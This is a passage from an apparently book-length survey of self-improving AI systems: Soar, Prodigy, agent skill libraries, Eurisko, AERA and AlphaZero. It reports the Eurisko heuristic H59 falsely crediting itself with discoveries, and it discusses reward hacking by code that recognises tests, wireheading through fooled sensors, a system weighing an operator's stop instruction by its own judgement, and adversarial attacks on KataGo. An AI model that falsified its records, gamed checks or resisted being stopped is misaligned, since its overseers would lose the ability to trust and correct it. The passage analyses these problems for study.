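Suppose a rule saves 50 ms on 2% of problems, and checking it takes 3 ms on every problem. It saves an average of 1 ms per problem but takes 3 ms to check, so its utility is −2 ms. The planner would be faster without the rule, even though it is correct and, when it applies, saves far more time than the check takes. The rule would have to apply to more than 6% of problems to be worth keeping.

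Prodigy estimated each rule's utility while solving problems and typically kept only about 20% of its rules. Suppose a system that takes 400 ms per problem learns 100 rules. Eighty are like the one above, and each adds 2 ms to the average time. The other 20 each save 50 ms on 10% of problems, for a utility of 2 ms after subtracting matching time. If the effects simply add up, keeping every rule raises the average time to 520 ms, and keeping only the 20 good ones lowers it to 360 ms.

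But the savings from different rules don't always add up. If two of the good rules avoid the same search on the same problems, together they still save only 5 ms on average but take 6 ms to check, so using both is worse than using neither, even though either one alone would help. *COMPOSER*, a later system, therefore measured how much a rule would improve the particular planner it was being added to, and adopted the rule only if an improvement was highly probable. Wu and colleagues' Statistical Gödel Machine applies a similar kind of acceptance test to self-modification in general.

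Prodigy proved that a rule was correct, but used timings to decide whether to keep it. A Gödel machine, by contrast, also has to prove that a change is useful. Prodigy had no guarantee that a rule would save time, but it could judge the rule after trying it on some problems.

### Expensive chunks

Minton's formula can identify a rule that applies too rarely. In Soar, a single rule could also take a very long time to check. Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom (1990), in *The Problem of Expensive Chunks and its Solution by Restricting Expressiveness*, measured eight tasks before and after chunking. In the table, an overall speed-up below 1 means Soar became slower.

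| Task | Reduction in actions (factor) | Increase in time per action (factor) | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight Puzzle | 6.5 | 6.7 | 0.99 |
| 2-Queens | 5.2 | 17 | 0.32 |
| Grid | 13.5 | 17 | 0.85 |
| Magic square | 6.6 | 25 | 0.25 |
| Syllogisms | 11.6 | 1.1 | 10.27 |
| Monkey and bananas | 6.2 | 1.2 | 5.16 |
| Water jug | 9.1 | 1.8 | 5.22 |
| Farmer | 11.1 | 2.2 | 5.04 |

Soar took fewer actions in every task after learning, but the magic square took four times as long as before. The 2-Queens task became three times slower after Soar had added only three rules, so the number of rules was not the problem. Chunks that took a lot of computation to use were rare. Only these four tasks, among several dozen in Soar's history, had produced them. But as long as such chunks were possible, nobody could guarantee that learning would not slow Soar down.

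This happens because checking whether a rule applies can itself require a search. Suppose a rule applies if a path of six connections leads from one point to another. If every point has four connections, the matcher may have to follow 4^6, or 4,096, paths. The original search may have tried only a few of them, because other rules guided it towards the destination. Those rules cannot guide the matcher, because Soar's knowledge doesn't affect how it works. *Bounding the Cost of Learned Rules* points out that using a learned rule can therefore take longer than solving the problem without it. Newell and Simon's caution also applies here, because the search may only have moved from the problem solver to the matcher.

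In 1985, Laird and colleagues warned that any part of a system that learning cannot improve will come to dominate the running time, as the matcher later did.

Tambe and colleagues' remedy was to restrict what the rules can express by allowing each attribute of an object only one value. A point can no longer have four values for "connected to", but it can have one neighbour to the north, one to the east and so on. The matcher then has at most one possibility to follow for each condition, so the work of checking a rule grows only in proportion to its number of conditions. But the rules become narrower. A path north and then east needs a different rule from a path east and then north, where one rule used to cover both. The restriction also guarantees only that rules are quick to check, and some of these rules are still useless.

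Forgetting rules worked for Prodigy, but Soar could not do it. Chunking only added rules, and Soar could not examine the ones it had, so when it created a rule, it had to limit the computation that rule would require.

### Skill libraries in language-model agents

Many agents built on language models keep a library of skills, which are files of instructions for recurring tasks. In Anthropic's design, the model's context includes every skill's name and description, and the model opens the full file only if the skill seems relevant. The descriptions resemble a rule's conditions because the model has to process them even on tasks that need no skill.

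Skills can reduce search. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) found that they help mainly by keeping an agent to a reliable procedure (65.7%), and seldom by adding facts (4.5%). *Repo2Skill-Evo* (2026) gave agents skills in addition to the source code in tests on ten software projects. Average use fell 13%, from 272,620 to 237,020 tokens (the units of text a model processes), while the quality of the work hardly changed.

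Choosing the right skill gets harder as the library grows. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) measured how often GPT models chose the right one. According to the survey *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), the models chose correctly 96–98% of the time with 16 to 32 skills, but only 78% with 128 and 64% with 256. The skills were synthetic, and the models didn't have to carry out any tasks.

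In *Lost in Implicit Routing* (2026), agents had to choose skills while working on a task. When the number of irrelevant skills rose from 0 to 1,000, the share of relevant skills they loaded fell from 73.6% to 27.4%. The same models picked out 73.9% of the relevant skills from the full library when choosing was their only task, so they could still recognise the right skills but failed to look for them during other work.

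*Skill-Use* (2026) found that most of the drop came between one skill and ten, with little further change up to 30, and described this as an entry cost instead of a steady decline. Its libraries were too small to rule out a further decline at the larger sizes used in the other tests. The comparison with Soar is also imperfect, because an expensive chunk made Soar slow, while a large skill library can make an agent overlook the knowledge it needs.

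Current remedies resemble the old ones. *Selm* (2026) scores each skill by how useful it has been on the tasks that used it, and retires skills with low scores. The score omits the extra work a skill adds to all the other tasks, which Minton's formula would include. *What Should a Skill Remember?* (2026) counts both the tokens in a skill file and those the agent uses afterwards. Cutting a file from 2,000 tokens to 500 saves nothing if the agent then uses 3,000 to work out what the missing part explained.

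*EASE* (2026) provides some evidence that a smaller skill library can be better. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, its method's library averaged 34.0 skills, compared with 57.7 for an earlier method. Success rates were 3.4 to 5.0 percentage points higher, and token use was 4.5% to 17.1% lower. But the method also changed what the skills contained, so the smaller size may not explain the whole gain.

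### Errors in learned rules

People can read Prodigy's rules and trace each one to the theory that produced it, but errors in the theory can make the rules wrong. For example, the conclusion that every happy human likes himself or herself depends on the statement that happy people are pleasant. If some are not, it no longer follows. Correcting the statement doesn't remove the rule derived from it, so someone has to find every rule that depended on the mistake. Zito-Wolf objected more generally that Prodigy needs a complete and correct theory of its domain, which is unrealistic for most real-world domains.

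A wrong rejection rule is riskier than a wrong preference rule, because it can remove the only acceptable plan, while a wrong preference may only waste time. Prodigy learned preferences from conflicts between goals because some problems have unavoidable conflicts, and a rejection rule would have excluded every solution to them.

Tambe and Rosenbloom, in *On the Masking Effect*, described how a learned rule can hide a better solution that the original search would have found, and linked this to overgeneral rules. Suppose a hospital robot learns to take the long corridor to a ward while the short one is closed, but its rule omits the closure. After the short corridor reopens, the rule still fires, so the robot never reaches the impasse that would lead it to learn the better route. Minton's utility formula would not reveal the mistake, because it counts the search time the rule saves but does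 not include the extra travel time.

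## Eurisko and AERA: learned knowledge judged by experience

Soar and Prodigy could learn only rules that followed from what they already knew. Eurisko, which Douglas Lenat conceived in 1976, made new heuristics by altering old ones and kept a record of how well they worked. No theory guaranteed that a new heuristic would work, so Eurisko judged it by that record. AERA, a 2013 design for a system that has to act in real time, uses a similar test.

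### From AM to Eurisko

Eurisko grew out of AM, the program Lenat wrote for his doctoral thesis at Stanford. *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics* describes how AM applied about 250 heuristics to a hundred incomplete concepts from set theory. AM kept a queue of small tasks, each with reasons that set its priority. In one hour it rediscovered hundreds of familiar concepts, including the natural numbers and arithmetic.

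*Discovery Systems* (Haase, 1987) explains how AM reached the prime numbers. One heuristic defined a new concept for the overlap when some, but not all, examples of one concept were also examples of another. AM found that some factorisations were pairs, defined a concept for those, and reached the primes by looking at which numbers factored that way. Another heuristic restricted addition to primes, and the sums turned out to be the even numbers. This led AM to Goldbach's conjecture, the unproved claim that every even number above two is the sum of two primes.

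AM's discoveries then dried up, and Lenat explains why in *EURISKO*, his 1983 account of the later program. AM defined each concept by a short test in the programming language Lisp. The test for a "set of sets" checked that something was a set and that all its members were sets. Replacing "set" with "list" throughout gave a test for lists of lists, which is also a sensible concept. Lenat concluded that AM had been searching among short Lisp programs, and that this worked because Lisp expresses common mathematical ideas briefly. As AM built on its own results, the definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and far fewer changes produced anything useful. Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), drew the wider lesson that discovery depends on how closely the form of a concept matches its content.

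AM also couldn't invent heuristics for the new fields it opened up. Lenat next had the program explore heuristics as another subject, but the results were terrible. Each heuristic had an IF part and a THEN part. Many of these parts were over a page of code, and a small change nearly always ruined them. Over six years, Lenat broke them up into dozens of short labelled entries, called slots, which cut the average piece of code from 60 lines to 3. Changes then began to produce usable heuristics.

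### How Eurisko changed a heuristic

Eurisko stored everything, including its heuristics, as units, which are records made up of slots. A heuristic's slots included a quick test of whether it might be relevant, a fuller test, its actions, and a worth between 0 and 1,000. The worth reflected how useful the unit had been, based on factors such as how much processor time it had wasted and whether changes to it had been useful.

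Lenat traced what happened to a heuristic called H12:

1. H12 had succeeded many times. Another heuristic proposed generalising anything that often succeeds, so Eurisko added a task to its queue to generalise H12.
2. When it reached the task, a third heuristic replaced AND with OR in H12's quick test and saved the result as a new heuristic, H12′.
3. H12′ passed the quick test much more often than H12, but passed the full test no more often. The quick test took just as long as before.
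4. Eurisko deleted H12′ and wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake. One banned replacing AND with OR in any condition of a heuristic, another banned generalising the quick test at all, and another banned changing the main connective in any slot.
5. Most of these rules were probably too sweeping, so Eurisko followed each one only some of the time and recorded the results. It eventually kept the ban on replacing AND with OR, and a variant of the ban on generalising the quick test.

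Suppose H12's quick test had two independent conditions, each true for 20% of tasks. The test would let through 4% of tasks if the conditions were joined by AND and 36% if they were joined by OR. H12′ would run its full test nine times as often as H12 and gain nothing from the extra runs.

The episode is a small case of recursive self-improvement, since Eurisko ended up with a rule for making better changes to its rules. Such rules take a lot of effort to learn. Lenat estimated that testing a heuristic takes about ten times as much effort as testing an ordinary concept, because the heuristic may have to produce a dozen concepts before anyone can judge it. He had also stored Eurisko's main control loop as units so that the program could rewrite it, but its rewrites always introduced bugs.

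### The fleet tournaments

Eurisko's best-known results came from a war game, Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron, in which each player spends a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet of spaceships. More than a hundred pages of rules govern the ship designs, which usually decide the battle. A ship has about 50 parameters with roughly ten values each, so there are about 10^50 possible ships, and a fleet can have up to 100 ships.

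Lenat entered 146 concepts by hand, along with a starting fleet of 20 large ships much like those most human players chose. Eurisko altered the fleet and simulated a battle between the old and new versions. It compared the winner with the loser, wrote several rules that could explain the result, and checked them against earlier battles. If more than one rule survived, it designed new fleets that each followed one rule and broke the others. It used the surviving rules to limit which changes it tried next.

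Eurisko found one design rule by accident, when the only survivor on the losing side of a simulated battle was a tiny lifeboat that nothing could hit. It also lowered its ratings of weapons that kept losing. It cut the worth of energy guns from 500 to 100 because ships could carry enough armour to be immune to them.

The final fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and armed with many small missile weapons. It won the national tournament in 1981, although nobody connected with the program had ever played the game. In a typical battle, an opponent with 20 large ships sank about 15 of Eurisko's ships in the first exchange of fire and lost five of its own. After four exchanges, Eurisko had 46 ships left and the opponent had one.

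The organisers changed the rules for 1982, which made many of Eurisko's designs illegal or useless. Most of its general heuristics still held, including one that favoured values that are nearly, but not quite, extreme. Eurisko used them to design a fleet of mostly fast, unarmoured ships, which also won. The second victory is better evidence than the first that Eurisko had learned something reusable, although it reused that knowledge only in a revised version of the same game.

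Lenat acknowledged that Eurisko had found loopholes rather than principles of naval design. In the 1981 rules, for example, a hit on the crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, still enough to run the ship. This was a success because Lenat wanted to win the tournament, but it would have been reward hacking if he had wanted a realistic warship.

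### Circuits and other subjects

Lenat and James Gibbons, a Stanford engineer, also applied Eurisko to three-dimensional computer chips. Eurisko quickly rediscovered well-known components, including a standard type of transistor. Gibbons thought the program was working at too fine a level of detail, so they had it design conduction paths instead. Heuristics that favoured symmetry then led to a device that computes two logical functions at once with only seven regions of material. About one in 500 plausible candidates was interesting, and the search took roughly ten times as much computing as designing the fleets.

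In a simulation of biological evolution, random mutation made almost no progress. When learned heuristics chose which traits to change together, a single generation could produce an animal with thicker, whiter fur, more fat and smaller ears. This was one of Lenat's clearest comparisons between guided and unguided search, although he gave no figures for it.

Eurisko did less well in mathematics. In about 500 hours, it considered a thousand new concepts and found 200 interesting ones, including 11 useful heuristics, but none was a powerful new heuristic specific to set theory or number theory. Lenat suspected that mathematicians had already found whatever was easy to find. Eurisko also modified its own Lisp code, for example by substituting a faster equality test for a slower one, but most of these substitutions caused bugs and only a few helped.

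### How much was Lenat's own work

Lenat inspected the fleet-design runs about every 12 hours. He deleted heuristics that he considered invalid and rewarded those he understood and liked, so his own judgement was part of the acceptance test. The runs took 1,300 hours of processor time. On a single machine, this schedule would have given him roughly a hundred opportunities to intervene. He credited the 1981 victory 60% to himself and 40% to Eurisko, and wrote that neither could have won alone. He reported no run without his edits, so we cannot tell how far Eurisko would have got by itself.

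A person also had to type in concepts for every new subject. According to Alex_Altair, Swimmer963 and cubefox on LessWrong, this led Lenat to begin Cyc, a database of millions of common-sense facts.

Haase, who partly rebuilt both programs, found a similar human contribution in AM. AM's step from sets to numbers came from a heuristic that replaced every item in a list with the same mark, so that any two lists of the same length became equal. Lenat named the resulting lists "Numbers", but AM represented them only as lists. The heuristic could do nothing further with them, so it worked only once. Haase argued that a discovery program stalls unless it can feed its new concepts back into the process that produced them.

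Other critics objected to the standard of evidence. Ritchie and Hanna (1984), in *AM*, called the program's techniques "somewhat obscure in spite of the impressive performance". Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, considered AM a methodological failure because nobody had run follow-up studies to establish why it succeeded and failed. This is a little harsh, since Lenat spent years trying to explain AM and published its weaknesses. But his explanations mostly came after the fact, and he admitted that testing them on the same experiences that had suggested them was circular.

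For decades, outsiders couldn't examine Eurisko's source code because Lenat kept it to himself, and he later said that he had no copy. In November 2023, White_Flame reported in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* that both programs were in SAILDART, a public archive of old Stanford computer files. White_Flame had found them by searching for file names mentioned in Lenat's thesis. The files had been password-protected until Lenat's death. Another programmer has since run Eurisko "with almost no changes".

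The discovery shows that Eurisko was a real, working program, which some people had come to doubt after years without code to inspect, but it doesn't confirm the tournament results. Anyone repeating the fleet design would have to decide how to handle Lenat's edits, and a run without them would be more informative.

### A heuristic that took credit for others' discoveries

One of the first heuristics Eurisko wrote, H59, soon reached a worth of 999 out of 1,000. Lenat read it but couldn't see what was so good about it. After monitoring it, he found that whenever Eurisko made a highly rated conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

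A false entry in the records is an easy way for a heuristic to get a high worth, so this required no intention to cheat. A heuristic normally has to contribute to a discovery to earn credit, but H59 only needed other heuristics to make discoveries. When other considerations were equal, Eurisko ran heuristics with a higher worth first, so the false credit could also have given H59 more running time.

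Lenat found this kind of fault particularly hard to prevent, because the heuristics could modify any of Eurisko's code, including any safeguard he added. He eventually protected a small layer of code so that they could not modify it.

H59 left the scoring method alone but falsified its inputs, so protecting only the method would not have stopped it. The protected code also has to control the list of discoverers, for example by recording which heuristic was running when Eurisko made the conjecture. Even then, a heuristic could earn undeserved credit by producing trivial variations on highly rated conjectures.

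Lenat also found the problem more easily because H59 was short enough for a person to read and its score was high enough to attract attention. A heuristic that put its name on only one discovery in ten might have ended up with an ordinary score, and Lenat would have had less reason to examine it.

In another incident, Eurisko produced a heuristic according to which all machine-made heuristics were terrible and should be deleted. By luck, that heuristic was one of the first deleted. If Eurisko had made the deletions in a different order, it might have lost much of what it had learned. A protected scoring method would not have prevented such a loss, but a protected backup would have let Lenat undo the deletions.

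### AERA: growth from a small seed

In *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement*, Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues (2013) presented AERA (Autocatalytic Endogenous Reflective Architecture) as a design for machines that keep learning after they leave the laboratory. "Autocatalytic" means that the system's components produce and maintain one another, "endogenous" that its behaviour comes from its own operation and goals, and "reflective" that it can analyse and rewrite its own structure.

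AERA begins with a seed, just enough code and knowledge from its designers to start interacting with the world. It then builds models of its surroundings and its own operation, and uses them to predict events and choose actions. During its normal work, it adds components as it learns and discounts those that perform badly. Suppose one model predicts that a door will open within two seconds of a button press, and the prediction is correct 19 times out of 20. AERA has good reason to rely on that model. If someone then rewires the button, the predictions start to fail, and AERA has to learn a new model.

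AERA also has to choose what to process, because its computing power is limited. Suppose 200 events arrive every second, AERA can process 20, and ten matter to its goals. A random choice would catch one of the ten on average, while a well-informed choice could catch them all, giving the system ten times as much relevant experience to learn from. A scheduler assigns changing priorities to many parallel lines of reasoning. Learning, planning and control of attention run at the same time, because a machine in a changing environment has to keep acting while it learns.

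The improvement can become recursive because better models help the system choose which events to attend to, which in turn helps it build better models. Nivel and colleagues call the process "bounded" because the system's mission, architecture and resources all limit it.

AERA's developers implemented a prototype and report that it learned to hold real-time conversations with people, using more than one channel of communication, by observing the interaction as it took place. Conversation is a demanding test because the system has to interpret what someone is doing while deciding how to respond. However, AERA is meant to handle many unfamiliar tasks and environments, and success at one task is only modest evidence that it can.

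### What AERA gives up with the proof

Nivel and colleagues assume that a system will always have too little knowledge and too few resources, and that its environment may enter states that neither it nor its designers have seen before. They therefore expect the system to make its best effort, not to behave optimally. These assumptions also count against the Gödel machine's proof search. Proving how a change will work out requires true axioms about the environment, and nobody can write detailed axioms for a world they can't describe in advance. Searching for a proof also uses computing power that the system needs to act on time.

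A Gödel machine can use probabilistic axioms, and its solver keeps acting while it searches for a proof that a change to itself would be useful. But it may never find one, whereas AERA can use a model as soon as the model predicts well. Two of AERA's co-authors, Steunebrink and Schmidhuber, had published designs for Gödel machines two years earlier, so people who knew the proof-based approach well also saw a reason to pursue this one.

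However, AERA can discover a harmful change only from its effects. Suppose a new component causes a serious failure once in every 1,000 uses, independently. The probability that it completes its first 100 uses without failing is 0.999^100, or about 90%. It would take about 3,000 uses to have a 95% chance of seeing even one failure. Learning from failures is acceptable when they are conversational mistakes, but a single failure might destroy an industrial plant or bring down a power grid.

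Nivel and colleagues accept a related limit. An AERA system may act differently when a situation recurs because it has learned something in the meantime, so they restrict AERA to missions that don't require strict determinism. Yet they suggest that such systems might eventually control machinery such as power grids, cars and plants. Operators of such machinery would want assurance that earlier safety tests still apply after the system has learned more, which AERA's design doesn't provide.

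### What a fixed part secures

Lenat protected part of Eurisko's code to stop heuristics from corrupting the way the program evaluated them. Nivel and colleagues protect the management of AERA's motivations, because a system that could rewrite it might escape its designers' constraints. Neither protection replaces the other, since a component like H59 could still get a high rating in a system with unchangeable goals if it could falsify its record of success. An accurate record, in turn, provides little assurance if the system can choose new goals for itself.

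A system can set aside a motivation without ever rewriting it. Nivel and colleagues want AERA to set priorities among its top-level goals and constraints, and to postpone or discard some of its primary objectives when resources run short. If "avoid overloading the cable" has a lower priority than "keep the hospital supplied", the system may overload the cable in an emergency without rewriting either. The designers may want this, but they have to decide on the priorities in advance and separately identify any constraint that the system must never set aside.

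The learned models also affect what a fixed goal means in practice. If a power-grid controller's models predict only the reading of its voltage sensor, the controller can rate disturbing the sensor as highly as correcting the voltage, which is the wireheading problem again. AERA requires the system to model its own sensors and motors so that it can recognise when they fail. This would help, but a good model of the sensor also includes the information needed to fool it.

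Like a Gödel machine's utility function, fixed motivations preserve the designers' mistakes. The rule forbids only changes that the system makes itself, so in principle the designers could correct a bad goal from outside. However, Nivel and colleagues want AERA to run for long periods without its designers' intervention, and say that an operator can't control it directly. It takes instructions only indirectly and evaluates them using what it already knows. An operator who tells it to stop is therefore relying on it to judge, from what it has learned, that the instruction is a good one, unless the designers built a way to stop it into the fixed part.

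## AlphaZero: search that trains its own heuristic

Eurisko judged its heuristics by their past record, but one heuristic falsified that record, and Lenat had to check it by hand. DeepMind's AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), gets feedback that no human needs to check. It searches ahead from a position and trains a neural network to predict what the search will find. Better predictions then make the next search more effective.

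### How the loop works

The network receives a position s and returns a pair (p, v). The first part, p, gives each legal move a probability, which determines the moves the search tries first. The second, v, predicts the result of the game on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win, so the search can evaluate a position without playing the game to the end. Silver, Hubert and colleagues, in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, describe a training cycle that starts from random weights:

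1. The program plays a game against itself. Before each move, it simulates possible continuations by Monte Carlo tree search.
2. Each simulation follows promising moves until it reaches a position it has not yet evaluated. The network evaluates that position, and the program updates the average value of every move on the path.
3. The program picks its move according to how often the simulations tried each one.
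4. When the game ends, the rules determine the result z, which is −1, 0 or +1.
5. Training adjusts the network so that p moves closer to π, the share of simulations that tried each move, and v moves closer to z. The next games use the adjusted network.

AIXI's planning considers every sequence of actions, but this search is selective. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, give the selection rule for AlphaGo Zero, the Go program from which AlphaZero developed. At each position, a simulation takes the move a with the highest value of

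Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √(Σ_b N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a)),

where Q is the average value found so far after move a, P is the network's probability for it, N is the number of times the search has tried it, and c sets the amount of exploration.

Suppose c is 1 and there are two legal moves, A and B. The network gives A a probability of 0.8 and B 0.2. The search has tried A 15 times, with an average value of 0.1, and B once, with a value of 0.3. A scores 0.1 + 0.8 × 4/16 = 0.3 and B scores 0.3 + 0.2 × 4/2 = 0.7, so the search tries B. If the network values the new position at 0.1, B's average falls to 0.2 and its score to 0.47. That is still higher than A's new score of 0.31, so the search tries B again. If the network values the new position at −0.7 instead, B's score falls to 0.07 and the search returns to A.

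Training reduces the loss

(z − v)² − Σ_a π_a log p_a + k‖θ‖²,

where θ stands for the network's weights and the last term penalizes large ones. Suppose the search ends with 30 simulations on A and 70 on B, and the program wins after predicting 0.2. The first term is then 0.8², or 0.64, and the second is 1.19. If the network had given the moves probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, matching the search, the second term would have been only 0.61.

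Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) published the same idea for the board game Hex in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, a few months before AlphaGo Zero appeared. They called it expert iteration, with the search as the expert and the network as an apprentice that imitates it. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) explains that a search finds strong moves in one position but learns nothing that applies to others, whereas a network can generalise.

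Their experiment separates the two contributions well. They first trained a network to imitate a plain tree search that ran 10,000 simulations per move, and the network won 87 of 162 games against that search. They then used the network to guide the search, and the combination won 97% of games against the plain version. The network halved the search's speed, but a plain search with twice as many simulations won only 56% of games.

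Anthony and colleagues also point out that in each round the apprentice can at most match the expert, and may imitate it imperfectly. If the search stops finding better moves than the network already proposes, the network has nothing more to learn from it.

AlphaGo Zero replaced its current network with a new one only if the new one won more than 55% of 400 games between them. A network of equal strength would pass this test by luck about 2% of the time. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) explains that AlphaZero dropped the test and always used the latest weights. Its training still reached a similar strength in every independent run.

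### How far learning replaced search

In the final AlphaZero study, the program examined about 60,000 chess positions per second, while Stockfish, a champion chess engine with hand-built heuristics, examined 60 million. AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. It also beat Stockfish when given a tenth as much thinking time, examining about one ten-thousandth as many positions.

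The saving in computation was much smaller than these counts suggest, because evaluating a position with a large network takes far more arithmetic than Stockfish's evaluation did. Both programs had 44 processor cores, but AlphaZero also had four tensor processing units (TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks). The match was still fairer than the one in the 2017 preprint, which fixed the thinking time at one minute per move and gave Stockfish one gigabyte of memory for storing positions.

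AlphaZero learned chess in nine hours, with 5,000 TPUs generating its training games, for a total of 45,000 TPU-hours. It uses about 12 TPU-hours in a tournament game with three hours per side, so generating the training games took as much TPU time as playing about 3,750 tournament games.

Search remained important after training. With five seconds per move, the strongest AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185, on a scale where a 200-point lead predicts winning about 75% of games. Its network alone, playing the most probable move without looking ahead, had a rating of 3,055, close to AlphaGo Fan's 3,144. AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European Go champion in 2015, used search and ran on 176 graphics processors.

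*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) measured the same difference in chess. The table gives Elo ratings from one tournament, which included Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's principles.

| Program | Move probabilities only | Position values only | With 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
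| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

Leela's value network alone was nearly as strong as AlphaZero with search, yet Leela still gained 440 points from searching.

Ruoss and colleagues also trained a network to imitate Stockfish's evaluations. Producing the 15.3 billion examples took the equivalent of 8,864 days of Stockfish's time on a single processor. Without explicit search, the network earned a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast online games against people. In the tournament it scored 2299, well below the 2711 of the Stockfish version it had imitated. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) also describes BT4, a 15-layer Leela network, as grandmaster-level without search, but in that paper BT4 played only five games against a person, winning all of them.

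Learned knowledge occasionally succeeds where an enormous search fails. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a game in which Leela, in a lost position, built a fortress, a defence that the stronger side cannot break. Stockfish searched 11 billion positions and still evaluated its position as far better. Its evaluation corresponded to a winning probability of over 99% for more than 100 moves, but the game was a draw. This single game was hand-picked, but engine developers have also come to value learned evaluation. Stockfish 17 combines its conventional search with a neural network, according to *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025).

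Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how much search additional training can replace. He trained AlphaZero-style programs to play Hex on a 9×9 board. With ten times as much training computation, a program needed only about one-fifteenth as much search to play equally well, down to a search of a single position.

Suppose training takes a million units of computation and each move then takes 15. Ten times the training adds nine million units and saves 14 per move, so it reduces total computation after about 643,000 moves. Jones was surprised that training could replace search with so little computation, since search has to solve only the current position, while training has to prepare the network for every position that might arise.

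### Mathematics and language models

DeepMind's AlphaProof applies the loop to mathematics. A position is an unfinished proof in Lean, a formal language whose checker verifies every step, and a move is the next step of the proof. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues trained AlphaProof on millions of problems that a language model had translated into Lean (*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, 2025). At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, it solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the hardest one.

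For hard problems, AlphaProof generates many variants, trains on them and then returns to the original. This took days per problem at the Olympiad, where contestants have nine hours for all six. People had translated the competition problems into Lean by hand. Lean's checker rules out invalid proofs, but the translation can still be wrong.

Developers also train language models by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its own attempts. In a common version for math and programming, the model writes several complete answers, a program checks them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reports that this training raised one model's score on a 2024 American school math competition from 15.6% to 71.0%. DeepSeek also tried a tree search like AlphaZero's but couldn't get it to improve the model repeatedly.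 Text has far more possible continuations than a chess position, and the company found it hard to train a network to judge half-finished answers.

In July 2025, experimental language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. They wrote their proofs in ordinary language within the contest's time limit.

Some of the gains from this kind of training are savings in search. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, compared models before and after such training. The trained models solved more problems on the first attempt, but the original models solved more when allowed many attempts. If training raises the chance of a correct answer from 2% to 50%, the average number of attempts needed falls from 50 to two, even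 though the model can't solve any new problems. Achille and Soatto would count this as progress, since they propose measuring intelligence by success per unit of computing time. But the original models' advantage over many attempts suggests that training can also make some rare, useful answers even rarer.

### What stays fixed, and how far this is self-improvement

AlphaZero cannot change the rules, the reward for winning or the training procedure. DeepMind describes the program as starting with no knowledge beyond the rules, but the rules give it an unusual advantage because they let it simulate the exact result of any move and score finished games without error. People also chose the network's structure, the number of simulations and the schedule for reducing the size of training adjustments.

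DeepMind (2017) wrote that AlphaGo Zero "becomes its own teacher", which is accurate in one respect, because the program produces its own training data. A stronger network makes the search produce better data for the next round of training, which is a narrow form of recursive self-improvement.

However, getting better at chess doesn't improve the procedure that turns games into better weights, which stays the same throughout training. AlphaZero also starts from random weights for each game, so learning chess doesn't help it learn Go. Once training ends, the network stays fixed, unlike language models that change their own weights.

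The fixed rules also make reward hacking difficult. The designers want the system to win under the rules of chess, and no legal move changes how a game is scored. Reinforcement learning for language models often relies on weaker checks. If the reward comes from software tests, a model may get it by writing code that recognises the tests instead of code that solves the task.

### Failures that ordinary play does not reveal

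Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) acknowledged in *AlphaZero* that AI systems can master a skill and still fail when the task is slightly modified. The clearest evidence of this in Go is from attacks on KataGo, an open-source program trained with a loop like AlphaZero's.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo. Their first version got KataGo to end the game too early, so KataGo lost under the scoring rules the researchers used. Go players objected that this exploited a technicality. A later version got KataGo to form a large ring of stones around one of the attacker's groups, then surrounded and captured the ring. KataGo apparently detected the danger too late.

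This attack won more than 97% of games against KataGo when KataGo used enough search to play at a superhuman level, and 72% when KataGo ran ten million simulations per move, even though the attacking program lost to human amateurs. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur player, learned the method and beat a KataGo-based program in 14 of 15 games without a computer's help.

KataGo had played tens of millions of games against itself without correcting this weakness. Suppose a kind of position arises once in ten million games of self-play. A program that trains on 44 million games, as AlphaZero did in chess, would see it about four times, which is too few to learn from. An opponent who knows about it can try to create such a position in every game. A high average score is therefore weak evidence of how well a system will do against someone looking for its mistakes.

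More search helped only partly, because the search relies on the same network. Silver and colleagues had suggested that the network's errors tend to cancel out when a tree search averages over many positions. That is plausible for errors that differ from one position to the next. But if the network misjudges every position that contains a large ring in the same way, averaging keeps the error and makes the wrong answer look better supported.

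Later defences helped against known attacks but not against new ones. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three of them and trained a fresh attacker against each:

- KataGo's developers had added hand-made examples of the ring positions to its training. The new attacker won 91% of games.
- The researchers alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. A new attacker won 81%.
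- They replaced KataGo's network with one of a different type, a vision transformer, and trained it from scratch. The attacker won 78%.

Most of the successful attacks were new variations on the ring attack. Go should be an easy case for a defender, since the rules are exact and training games are easy to generate. A system that proposes changes to its own code would face many more untested situations, and its acceptance test could have similar blind spots.

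### Learned optimisers

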